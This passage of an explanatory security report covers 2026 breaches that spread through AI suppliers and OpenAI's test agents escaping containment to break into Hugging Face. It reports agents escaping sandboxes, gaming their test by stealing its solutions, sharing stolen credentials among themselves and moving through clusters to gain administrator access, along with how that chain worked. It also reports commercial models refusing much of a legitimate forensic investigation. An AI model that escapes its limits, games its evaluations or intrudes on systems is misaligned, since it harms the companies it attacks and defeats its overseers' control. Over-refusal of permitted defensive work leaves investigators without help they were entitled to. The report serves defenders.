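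The study covers attackers who used one company's models, regardless of what they targeted, so it does not measure attacks on machine learning infrastructure specifically. Techniques for manipulating cloud systems and breaking out of containers were relatively uncommon in the data, though they were important in several of the cases above.

The data also ends in March 2026, so the 6.5 percent figure may already understate how often attackers use AI for lateral movement. The notebook intrusion that Clark describes happened two months later, and Sysdig called it the first it had captured in which an AI agent drove the attack. In July, AI agents also moved through the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the company's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

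## Why do breaches spread from one AI company to others?

An intruder can move between companies in much the same way as between machines. Suppose the chatbot company pays one business to host its website, another to test its model, and a third to run the model on rented chips, and gives each of them keys or data. On the graph of what an intruder can reach, each supplier is a new node with an arrow leading to the chatbot company. The chatbot company can limit what an intruder can reach through a supplier, but it can't control how easily the intruder gets into the supplier.

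### Why AI services hold their customers' keys

A service that uses a customer's API key has to send the real key to the model provider, so it must store the key in a form it can recover. It can't store only a hash, as a website can with passwords, because a website only needs to check that a password matches. Encrypting stored keys protects them if someone steals a disk or a backup. But the service's own programs have to decrypt the keys to use them, so an intruder who controls those programs can decrypt them too.

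In October 2026, an intruder breached Railway, a platform that hosts other companies' software. According to Railway's *Incident Report* (2026), the intruder combined several flaws, moved from one system to another and decrypted customers' environment variables, which often contain keys. The theft affected at most 1.85 percent of workspaces, or about 100,000.

A customer's risk grows with the number of suppliers. If the chatbot company gives keys to 10 suppliers and each has a 2 percent chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance that at least one has a breach is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. This estimate leaves out the suppliers' own suppliers, which caused some of the breaches below.

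At least nine platforms for AI developers disclosed security incidents in October 2026, according to *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, an analysis for the security company Wiz (Read and McCarthy, 2026). Read and McCarthy found no single flaw or piece of software that linked the attacks, but public reports described a common aim of finding stored environment variables, especially ones that gave access to AI models. Keys to AI models are easy to sell because of LLMjacking, the use of stolen credentials to run models on someone else's account.

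### Vercel and Braintrust

Vercel's breach in April 2026 began with Context.ai, an AI tool that a Vercel employee used. The tool automates office tasks and can connect to a Google Workspace account. SiliconANGLE's *Developer tooling provider Vercel discloses breach that exposed some users’ data* (2026) reports that a hacker broke into Context.ai, used it to log in to the employee's Google account, and from there reached the environment variables of some Vercel customers.

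Vercel gives variables extra protection if customers mark them as sensitive, and the intruder got only unmarked ones. Some of these may have held nothing important, but customers may have forgotten to mark others that held secrets.

The Context.ai breach may itself have begun with an infostealer. A security analyst told SiliconANGLE that the research company Hudson Rock had evidence linking the two. If that is right, malware on one computer eventually exposed the secrets of companies that may never have heard of Context.ai. Vercel called the number of affected customers "quite limited" without giving a figure. Security Point Break's *Vercel Discloses Breach Tied to Compromised AI Tool* (2026) reported that Vercel was still investigating whether the intruder had copied data out of its systems.

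Companies use Braintrust to test and monitor AI models, and many store their model providers' keys there, so one breach could expose many customers' keys. On 4 May 2026, after a report of suspicious behaviour, Braintrust discovered that someone had got into one of its AWS accounts. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that the account probably gave the intruder access to customers' keys. Published accounts don't explain how the intruder got in.

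*Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the notice in which Braintrust confirmed that the breach had affected one customer. Three others had reported suspicious spikes in their use of AI models. These figures are probably a minimum, since a thief may hold a key for some time before using it heavily.

Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that each tool of this kind becomes a "credential warehouse". He listed several companies that had probably stored keys at Braintrust, including the workspace company Notion, which later lost data through a different supplier.

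### The LiteLLM package and Mercor

An attacker can also reach many companies by tampering with software they all install. LiteLLM is a good target because the machines that run it often hold keys for several AI providers.

In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM's Python package. LiteLLM has over 95 million downloads a month, according to its documentation. Unit 42 found that the malware ran during routine automated work and collected cloud tokens, keys for logging in to other machines, and Kubernetes secrets. It also installed backdoors so that the attackers could return and move across clusters.

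The attackers also tampered with Trivy, a program that checks software for security problems. LiteLLM's developers believed that running Trivy in their build process had exposed the token they used to publish the package. A developer outside LiteLLM noticed the malicious package because a bug in it made their computer run out of memory, and without that bug the malware might have stayed hidden for much longer.

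Unit 42 cites outside researchers who believed that the wider campaign had taken data from 500,000 machines. That number is a poor guide to how many organisations suffered serious harm, because one company may have thousands of machines and many of the machines may have held nothing useful.

Mercor, a company that hires experts to produce training data for AI laboratories, said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM compromise. It has not published a detailed account of how the attackers got from the package to its data. Companies that had installed the package had to delete it and replace every credential the malware could have read.

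### Two break-ins at Fireworks

Fireworks runs and trains AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder reached secrets that a small number of customers had stored for evaluation jobs, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's updated bulletin. Fireworks has not said how the intruder got the credentials.

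The second break-in came through one of Fireworks' suppliers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes a 23 October attack on a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day, the intruder used the provider to reach development machines and run an unauthorised program, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks' bulletin does not name the provider.

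Across both incidents, the intruders reached billing records and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Uber Says Its Drivers' Licenses Were Stolen From an AI Vendor* (2026). Fireworks blamed a criminal group that wanted to resell access to language models. It found no effect on the service that answers customers' live requests, but people who had never used an AI model through Fireworks had personal data stolen.

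Notion had used Fireworks to sort customers' AI chats into categories. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives the dates on which it learned what had happened:

- On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data.
- Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted its data there on 4 November.
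- On 6 November, Fireworks said the intruders might have accessed real customer data after all.
- Notion contacted affected customers on 9 November.

Fewer than 1 percent of Notion's workspaces were affected, and most of the exposed chats had no label showing who wrote them. But an unlabelled chat can still contain a password, so Notion told affected customers to replace any credentials they had pasted into its AI. Fireworks had detected the second break-in on 24 October. Even if the chats were exposed then rather than earlier, a thief had 16 days to use any passwords in them before Notion warned customers.

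The ride-hailing company Uber lost much more sensitive data. *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that someone used compromised credentials at a service provider to reach Uber's data. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) says the data was in a cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks, and that Uber's alerts never went off. The credentials were valid, so the activity may have looked like the supplier's normal work. *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) reports that early notices listed about 7,870 people in three states, but the count later passed 149,000.

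### From Fireworks to the users of a coding tool

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has published the fullest account of how an intruder moved on from Fireworks. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attack went through these stages:

1. The attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied data from a storage area the two companies shared. It contained records of coding agents' work, mostly from 2025.
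2. A few records included credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used them to get into some of the online tools that Cursor's staff used.
3. Those tools held archived code, customer support conversations and more credentials, including some that users had sent to the support team.
4. On 29 October, the attacker used a stolen credential to put malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the server that delivered extensions to Cursor's users.

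The malicious copies were available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received them. Anthropic's product had no flaw, and the public source that Cursor copied its extensions from never held the malicious version.

The breach began with a key that gave only read access. The attacker couldn't change the shared records, but reading them was enough to find credentials with wider permissions. Fewer than 0.01 percent of Cursor's customers had API credentials exposed in the records, so a filter that removed nearly all secrets would still have left the attacker some credentials to use. Storing fewer old records would have reduced the risk more reliably.

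Cursor's monitoring detected the unauthorised activity. The attacker never reached the separate system from which Cursor releases its own program. If they had, the damage could have been much worse.

### Northflank, Trigger.dev and WorkOS

Northflank hosts applications and databases, and customers store keys there for their programs to use. On 30 October, it received an alert from Wiz at 11:43 UTC, and an engineer looked at it a minute later. At 13:40, almost two hours after the alert, the company told customers to replace their environment variables (Northflank, *Status Page*, 2026). By 15:12, several users had confirmed that someone had used their AI keys.

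As a precaution, Northflank told all its users to assume that the intruders had decrypted their variables. This doesn't prove that every customer lost a key. Cornelißen (2026), in *Northflank*, noted the next day that the company had not said how the attackers got in, how many customers they had affected or which AI providers' keys they had used.

Even less is public about Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks and AI agents for developers. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) confirms that the company disclosed a hack, but Read and McCarthy found that it had shared no technical details by 2 November.

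WorkOS provides login systems to other companies, so an intruder in its main service might have been able to reach many of them. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) reported that someone had used an AI-assisted hacking program to get into a tool for its sales staff. The breach looked like part of the same wave of attacks, but four days later WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) identified the source as a security researcher's AI agent that had escaped its test environment. The researcher came forward and said they had deleted the data.

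The tool was open to the internet by mistake, accepted a predictable credential meant only for developers' own machines, and had no limit on how fast anyone could make requests. The agent first got in on 25 October. WorkOS noticed on 30 October, after the agent had finished copying records in bulk, because an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system. WorkOS found no evidence that the agent had reached its production services, but the agent did reach contact details and summaries of conversations with customers, which a criminal could have used to write convincing phishing emails.

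### How the intruders got in

| Case | Entry method | Credentials taken | What the intruder reached | How someone noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, April 2026 | An employee's Google account, through Context.ai | API keys and other secrets in unprotected variables | Internal systems and some customers' settings | Not disclosed |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Probably a publishing token exposed through Trivy | Cloud tokens, login keys and Kubernetes secrets | Machines that installed the package; Mercor was among the victims | A bug in the malware |
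| Braintrust, May 2026 | An AWS account; method not disclosed | Probably customers' AI keys | At least one customer's AI account | A report of suspicious behaviour |
| Fireworks, 6 October 2026 | Internal credentials; how the intruder got them is not disclosed | Secrets stored for evaluation jobs | Some customers' accounts and billing data | Fireworks found the misuse; details not disclosed |
| Fireworks, 24 October 2026 | A cloud provider hosting research machines | Not fully disclosed | Development machines and more customer data | Fireworks detected it the same day; details not disclosed |
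| WorkOS, October 2026 | An exposed internal tool with a predictable credential | None reported | Sales and support data | An employee saw heavy use |
| Northflank, October 2026 | Not disclosed | Customers' variables, including AI keys | Customers' AI accounts | An alert from Wiz |
| Trigger.dev, November 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* covers breaches across all industries. Attackers got in with stolen credentials in 22 percent of them, by exploiting software flaws in 20 percent and by phishing in 16 percent. Third parties played a part in 30 percent, twice the share of the year before. These figures predate all the cases in the table, and Verizon defines third-party involvement broadly, to include flaws in suppliers' software.

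A stolen or guessed credential apparently helped the intruder get into four of the seven organisations or projects in the table: Vercel, LiteLLM, Fireworks and WorkOS. The other three have not explained how the intruder got in, so the share could be anywhere from 57 to 100 percent. This is not enough evidence to conclude that AI companies are unusually vulnerable to stolen credentials.

Even with full disclosure, these incidents wouldn't give a breach rate for AI companies. Companies that hold other people's keys have to warn their customers, so their breaches become public more often than those of companies that lose only their own data. Some victims never notice that they were breached. The cases also aren't independent, because one attacker can hit several companies, and Uber, Notion and Cursor all lost data through Fireworks. A rate would also require the number of companies that had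 no breach, which a list of incidents can't show.

Even a breach's entry method depends on which company is treated as the victim. If Cursor is the victim, its breach started with a stolen key, but if Fireworks is, Cursor's breach was a later stage of the Fireworks break-in.

### What customers can do

Wiz tracked two keys stolen from one of the breached suppliers. Read and McCarthy report that someone tested both within 30 minutes of the reported theft, during a one-minute sweep through keys from several organisations. For days afterwards, a program made between 14 and 120 calls a day with each key, apparently to check that it still worked. Four days after the first test, the thief began using one of the keys heavily, making about 800,000 calls to AI models in 30 hours before the owner dealt with the key.

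Cancelling the key during those four days would have prevented nearly all of that use. Routine replacement would probably have been too slow, because a key that is replaced every 90 days stays valid for an average of 45 days after it is stolen. Customers therefore need to be able to cancel a key as soon as a supplier reports a problem, which means knowing in advance where they use it and what will stop working without it.

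An intruder who has copied a key can still use it after the customer deletes it from the supplier's settings. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) reports that Northflank told customers to revoke keys with the companies that issued them and check usage and billing records. If the intruder still has access to the supplier's systems, they may also steal any replacement key stored there.

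A customer that gives each supplier its own key can cancel one without disrupting the others and can tell which supplier leaked it. The customer can also restrict each key to particular models, files or network addresses. Wiz followed two stolen keys that had been used heavily from the supplier's machines before thieves used them from elsewhere. A rule accepting only the supplier's addresses would have blocked the thieves' calls. Cursor added more restrictions of this kind after its breach. Such restrictions don't stop an intruder who works from the supplier's own machines, as one did at Fireworks.

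A spending limit would have cut off the 800,000 calls early, but the few test calls each day would have cost too little to reach it. A spending limit also doesn't protect data. To protect it, customers have to send suppliers less data, remove credentials before sending it, and delete old copies.

Some suppliers have started to make the credentials they store less useful to thieves. In November 2026, an intruder stole customers' credentials from Airbyte, which moves data between companies' systems. Tricot (2026) says in *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident* that the company has since replaced long-lived credentials with short-lived ones that have narrower permissions.

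### What customers cannot control

Customers can't choose when a supplier tells them about a breach, and the first account may be incomplete. Notion cut its connection to Fireworks within a day of hearing about the problem, but deleting its data there could not remove copies that the intruders already had. A customer may not know who its supplier's own suppliers are. Notion's relationship with Fireworks gave it no way to secure the cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines.

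Some customers give a supplier access to their accounts without issuing a key, so they have no key to replace after a breach. Companies that used Qubole, a service for processing large amounts of data, had set up their AWS accounts to trust Qubole's account. Morrow, Johnstone and Read (2026), in *Trusted by Default*, found that someone used credentials from Qubole's account to enter several customers' accounts between 14 and 26 October. The intruder collected secrets, read stored data and tested other credentials they found. To keep the intruder out, the customers had to know that the permission they had given Qubole still existed and then withdraw it, because replacing their own passwords would not have blocked that access.

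## What happened when Hugging Face was broken into in July 2026?

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets, so a break-in there could spread to many other companies. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was. On 21 July, OpenAI said the intruders were its own AI agents, which had escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability.

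AI agents carried out the attack without a person directing the individual steps. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test instead of working them out. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

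### From public tokens to internal clusters

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Anyone holding a token could upload files as its owner. The agent shared the tokens with the other agents.

The agents could not get into Hugging Face's internal systems with the tokens, but they got in by uploading a file. Programs called workers automatically process the datasets that users upload to Hugging Face. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset. Three minutes later, a worker opened it and returned some of its own settings, which included credentials for Hugging Face's services. That afternoon the agents used a second flaw to run commands on a worker, and they eventually ran commands on 41 of them.

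The workers ran in containers managed by Kubernetes. An agent used one worker's service account to read a stored credential for a tool that controls access to the company's clusters. The credential worked on several clusters and had full administrator rights. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* attributes those rights to a mistake in setting up the account, and says this mistake helped the agents more than any of the software flaws they found.

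OpenAI's report says the credential revealed about 54 clusters. It confirms that the agents gained administrator-level access to one and created a highly privileged container in another. They took less than 13 hours to get from their first command on a worker to this level of control.

They also collected credentials for databases, cloud storage, the staff messaging system and the company's private network. They used the private network to download four private code repositories on 13 July. One agent changed a private repository and proposed adding the change to Hugging Face's software, but the proposal was closed without being accepted. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC that day, after the security team cut off network access.

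### How much the agents did and what they left alone

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. By noze's count, 7,677 of them took place on Saturday 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. Around 4,900 were preparation on 9 and 10 July, before the agents reached the internal systems. They then spent about two and a half days in those systems.

Most of the actions failed. Hatagale reports that only 56 of them, about 0.3 percent, took data out (*Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*). The agents also seem to have avoided causing damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Forlini (2026) that whenever the agents sent the cloud platform a destructive command, they asked it only to simulate the result (*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

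Hugging Face found no changes to the public models, datasets or applications on its site. Its published software packages and container images matched their expected checksums, so users had not downloaded altered copies. The agents read an internal database but did not write to it, and noze reports that network records ruled out bulk copying from it.

The only customer content the agents accessed was in five datasets. Hugging Face first said these contained solutions to the agents' test and a related test. By early August, in the version Schneier quotes, Hugging Face said only that the datasets' names and files suggested a connection to the tests. The agents also saw some records of customers' searches.

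These findings are narrower than they may sound. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that an intruder can have the power to alter a company's software even if the company ships no altered software. That was the case here, since an agent changed a private repository. The network records show no bulk copying, but the agents still took the four repositories, a private file of 731 MB and a large number of credentials.

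### Using a language model to reconstruct the attack

The agents had used a machine outside Hugging Face as a base and left logs on it. Hugging Face recovered some of these logs while trying to stop the intrusion. At one minute per action, a person would need about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read all 17,600 actions.

Hugging Face used language models for most of this reading. The models put the actions in order, listed the credentials that the agents had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

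The models also helped to decode data that the agents had scrambled. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The rest became readable once Hugging Face worked out the scrambling method and found the key, which the agents had left in their own logs. Without the decoding, a company that replaced only the credentials it knew were stolen would have missed the other three quarters.

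Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models for the investigation, but they refused much of the work. The requests contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials from passing through another company.

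Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. An investigator and an attacker may send almost the same text, so a provider must know who is asking to help only the investigator. The provider could check customers in advance, but a company under attack has little time to apply. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises companies to test their chosen model on real attack material before they need it, and to keep a model they can run themselves.

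A reconstruction made by language models can contain errors. Wijk and colleagues also relied on AI agents to read OpenAI's records and described these agents as often unreliable. Hugging Face compared its results with its own platform's logs, and OpenAI later described the same route into Hugging Face. The main sequence of events is therefore well supported, but some details are less certain. For example, Hatagale and noze both say the attacking agents set up self-restarting programs on 11 machines, while OpenAI's report confirms full control of "at least one" machine.

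### Hugging Face's two accounts of its alerts

Hugging Face said in its announcement on 16 July that its monitoring had revealed the attack. The company uses a language model to pick out the important security signals, and it said "it was the correlation of those signals that flagged the compromise", meaning that the system had linked events from different sources.

The fuller account came on 27 July. According to the summary in ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), the system linked the signals into a coherent picture of an attack but did not rate the attack as serious enough to call the staff on duty. This delayed the company's response. Hatagale reads the account the same way and calls the problem "an escalation bug, not a blind spot".

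noze reads it differently, and says the signals were never assembled into a single picture while the attack was under way. All three agree that the alert's severity was too low. ZenML's and Hatagale's version seems more likely, because it is consistent with what Hugging Face said on 16 July. If noze is right, the first announcement was wrong about how the company found the attack, and not just incomplete.

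The agents had done most of their work on a Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face also hinted at the problem in its first announcement, which said that, among other improvements, a serious alert would now reach a member of staff within minutes on "any day of the week".

The delay can't have been longer than the two and a half days the agents spent inside, but 13 hours was enough for them to go from one worker to administrator rights. So when a company says it detected an intrusion, readers can't tell much about how well it was protected unless it also says when somebody acted.

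Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* notes that Hugging Face's systems had already blocked numerous attempts over several days and nobody had reacted. Monitoring systems often log a blocked attempt as routine, understandably, because the defence worked. But the agents kept trying until one attempt succeeded.

Paging staff about every blocked attempt would not have worked either, because they would soon have started ignoring the alerts. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company's own reconstruction, describes how hard it was to link thousands of weak signals while the agents were still trying new routes. The few successful actions were hidden among thousands of failed ones.

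### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The people who led the response in July did not know about the board or understand its importance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a port sweep | Staff traced it to the hacking test and let the test continue |
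| 5 July | An internal service failed, and staff found an unauthorised administrator account on it | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls | Staff investigated and began stopping the test the same day |

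A port sweep checks many machines to see which ones accept connections, and is a common way to explore a network. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. Responders found that the agents were using the message board and moving through the network, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

OpenAI has not fully explained this decision. One plausible reason is that the test asked agents to attack software, so a port sweep may have looked like part of the exercise. The same alert would have been much harder to dismiss on an ordinary office computer.

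Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to these missed warnings when OpenAI published its report on 26 August. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats them as the report's main lesson. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The alert on 19 July concerned requests involving accounts and permissions in OpenAI's own research systems, and came almost six days after the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face. Those requests were not part of the Hugging Face intrusion, so OpenAI might have taken even longer to discover its role if the agents had stopped after 13 July.

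The alert came at 12:03 UTC on a Sunday. At 14:43, the agents were reading 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud store. Staff began stopping the test at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI still had no reason to connect this with Hugging Face. The next day, its investigators found some of Hugging Face's credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company so it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also come across the name of an OpenAI server. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

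OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what the agents had done. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had stopped the test in response, and when they received an alert on 27 June, they let the test continue.

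### Was the attack new?

SANS, a security training organisation, published its diary when the only accounts available were the two companies' first announcements. The diary calls the techniques "mundane" and says that any defender would recognise the combination of exposed credentials and unknown software flaws. It argues that the attack was new because AI agents had put the whole of it together without supervision.

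Hugging Face's later reconstruction mostly supports this. It lists the weaknesses as unsafe processing of datasets, access to cloud credentials from the workers, overly broad permissions and long-lived credentials. The company says a capable human attacker could have found and used them. Several also appear in the notebook intrusions that Sysdig recorded and in the thefts from suppliers of AI companies.

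"Mundane" is a less convincing description of how the agents found the flaws. OpenAI says that both flaws the agents used to enter Hugging Face were zero-days, meaning that the software's developers did not know about them. Both were familiar kinds of mistake, but the agents still had to find them. Willison (2026) called the attack "very sophisticated", although he also recognised a classic pattern in its stages and thought that speed was the main difference from a human attack.

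SANS also said that the strongest models could solve only about 10 to 20 percent of the tasks in tests like this one. But according to OpenAI's report, 198 of the 898 tasks in its test had never been solved by any model, so its models had solved the other 700, or 78 percent, at least once. Solving a task once in many attempts is easier than solving it reliably, but one success may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

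Making more attempts raises the chance of a break-in, even if each attempt is unlikely to work. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a way in. A person who makes 100 attempts over a weekend has about a 5 percent chance of success (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰), while agents that make 10,000 have a more than 99 percent chance. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't, and 10,000 attempts on a system with no weakness will all fail. But a weakness that could once have gone unexploited for years may now be exploited within days, which is what Hugging Face meant when it wrote that fast attacks make ordinary weaknesses "more expensive for defenders".

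OpenAI's report goes further than SANS, calling the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. It says defenders should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or happens one step at a time. OpenAI expects criminals and other attackers to use groups of agents deliberately, and to improve on what its own agents did.

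There is some evidence that working together made the agents in the Hugging Face break-in more dangerous. One agent found the 14 user tokens and shared them with the rest. Another extracted a service credential from a worker, and an agent in a separate test run then used it. Shutting down the agent that stole the credential would not have stopped the others from using it, but cancelling the credential would have.

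Human criminals also share stolen credentials, and the agents did not always cooperate smoothly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent complaining that another agent's programs were blocking its work and that requests to pause had been ignored. The evidence that many agents can build on one another's discoveries is stronger than the evidence that they can run a well-organised campaign.

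The agents also had advantages that an outside attacker might lack. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test and gave some agents far more computing effort than its customers can buy. Their main model was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. These conditions limit what the case shows about the models available to criminals in July. They are less reason for reassurance about the future, and AI agents already carried out most of the work in the credential thefts that Google described in September.

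SANS advised readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until someone independent confirmed it, because describing a model as dangerously capable also advertises it. Wijk and colleagues have since confirmed some of the account. They read more than a thousand records of agents' work and took no payment from OpenAI beyond free use of its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they said nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They did not examine the damage inside Hugging Face or check OpenAI's own report, so the account of the damage still comes mainly from the two companies.

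Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects to the emphasis on autonomy for a different reason. He argues that describing the agents as having "gone rogue" makes their independence sound like the cause of the breach and draws attention away from OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made it possible. The warnings in May and June support him, because testing continued after people at OpenAI had seen the agents breaking out of their limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that OpenAI treats a deep problem with its models as mostly a matter of ordinary security.

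SANS and OpenAI give companies defending their own systems much the same advice, such as narrowing permissions and improving isolation. OpenAI's reading matters more for how quickly staff have to respond. The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face worker at 16:07 UTC on Saturday and had administrator-level access to its clusters by early Sunday. A security team that looked at the alerts on Monday morning would have recognised most of the techniques but been more than a day late.

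## How do layers of defence stop an intrusion part way?

Some controls can stop or slow an intruder before anyone reads an alert. On the night of 9 July 2026, an agent in OpenAI's hacking test broke out of its sandbox, a restricted environment for running code, and took control of the virtual machine around it. OpenAI reports that network controls then blocked the agent's attempt to reach the internet. The agent got out anyway by exploiting flaws in a package server, an internal store of software that the agents were allowed to use.

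Defence in depth means using several independent controls so that the failure of one does not decide the outcome.

### Why independence matters more than the number of controls

Suppose the chatbot company puts four controls between a stolen notebook login and its model weights, and each control fails to stop an intruder 20 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all four fail in 0.16 percent of attempts (0.2⁴ = 0.0016).

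Now suppose a single administrator credential can switch off all four controls, and an intruder gets it in 5 percent of attempts. In the other 95 percent, the intruder still has to beat each control separately. The total chance of success is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0016, or about 5.2 percent. That is about 32 times the 0.16 percent chance of beating all four controls separately.

| Controls | Share of attempts that succeed |
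|---|---|
| Four independent controls | 0.16% |
| Two independent controls | 4% |
| Four controls with a shared credential, stolen in 5% of attempts | 5.2% |
| The same, plus a fifth control that the credential also defeats | 5.0% |
| The same four, plus a fifth control that the credential does not defeat | 1.0% |
| The same four, with the credential stolen in only 1% of attempts | 1.2% |

Two independent controls reduce the risk more than four that share a credential. Adding a fifth control to those four hardly helps if the same credential defeats it, but otherwise cuts the risk by about four fifths. A company can't measure its controls' failure rates this precisely, and the controls may share other weaknesses, such as a software flaw or an overworked administrator.

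OpenAI also had a shared credential, an ordinary login that many research jobs used for the package server. In late June, agents exploited a flaw in the server to turn that login into administrator access. OpenAI removed the shared login from new jobs in early July and blocked the flaw, but the agents found another flaw in the same server and were back on the internet by 8 July.

The 0.16 percent figure also assumes that an intruder has to start again after every failure. If so, getting through four independent controls takes 625 attempts on average. An intruder who stays past each control already beaten needs only about five tries at each one, or 20 in total. Layers therefore work much better if defenders remove the intruder between tries, by cancelling stolen credentials and rebuilding the machines the intruder has used.

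### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each account only the access its work requires. It limits an intrusion from the moment the intruder logs in. In the graph of the chatbot company's system, making one token read-only was enough to keep an intruder who had got into a notebook from reaching the model registry.

Companies can also limit how long access lasts. An administrator who repairs the registry once a month doesn't need permission to change it on the other days. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company has reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold model weights or customer data.

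In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described two further limits. Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and the company's systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations. Like the address restrictions on suppliers' keys, the location check doesn't stop an intruder who works from one of the company's own machines.

Narrow access may have limited the damage in an April 2026 incident. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes how contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key. The key let them use Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors got no weights or customer data. But the commentary does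 not say whether they tried to, so the case is only weak evidence that the weights were well protected.

### Network segmentation

Segmentation can stop an intruder who has a valid credential but no route to the machine that accepts it. If the chatbot company blocks connections from its notebook server to the registry, an intruder who finds a registry key in a notebook can't use it from that server.

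Segmentation often fails at services that several parts of the network need, such as OpenAI's package server. OpenAI had set up the server partly as a safeguard, so that containers would not have to contact public software stores directly, but it became the agents' main way out.

OpenAI is now restricting outgoing connections from its research clusters to a list of approved destinations, and looking for indirect routes through shared services. High-risk jobs get two separate layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and another in the cluster's infrastructure. An intruder who gets past the sandbox's network rules should still face the cluster's.

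OpenAI is also trying to prevent jobs from changing their own network boundaries. In July, agents used stolen credentials to set up public load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to internal machines. This may have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to outsiders.

Anthropic has made a similar change, and its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. Engineers have to request any connection a job needs. If the clusters allowed traffic by default, someone would have to anticipate every connection an intruder might use.

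### Running untrusted files and code in isolation

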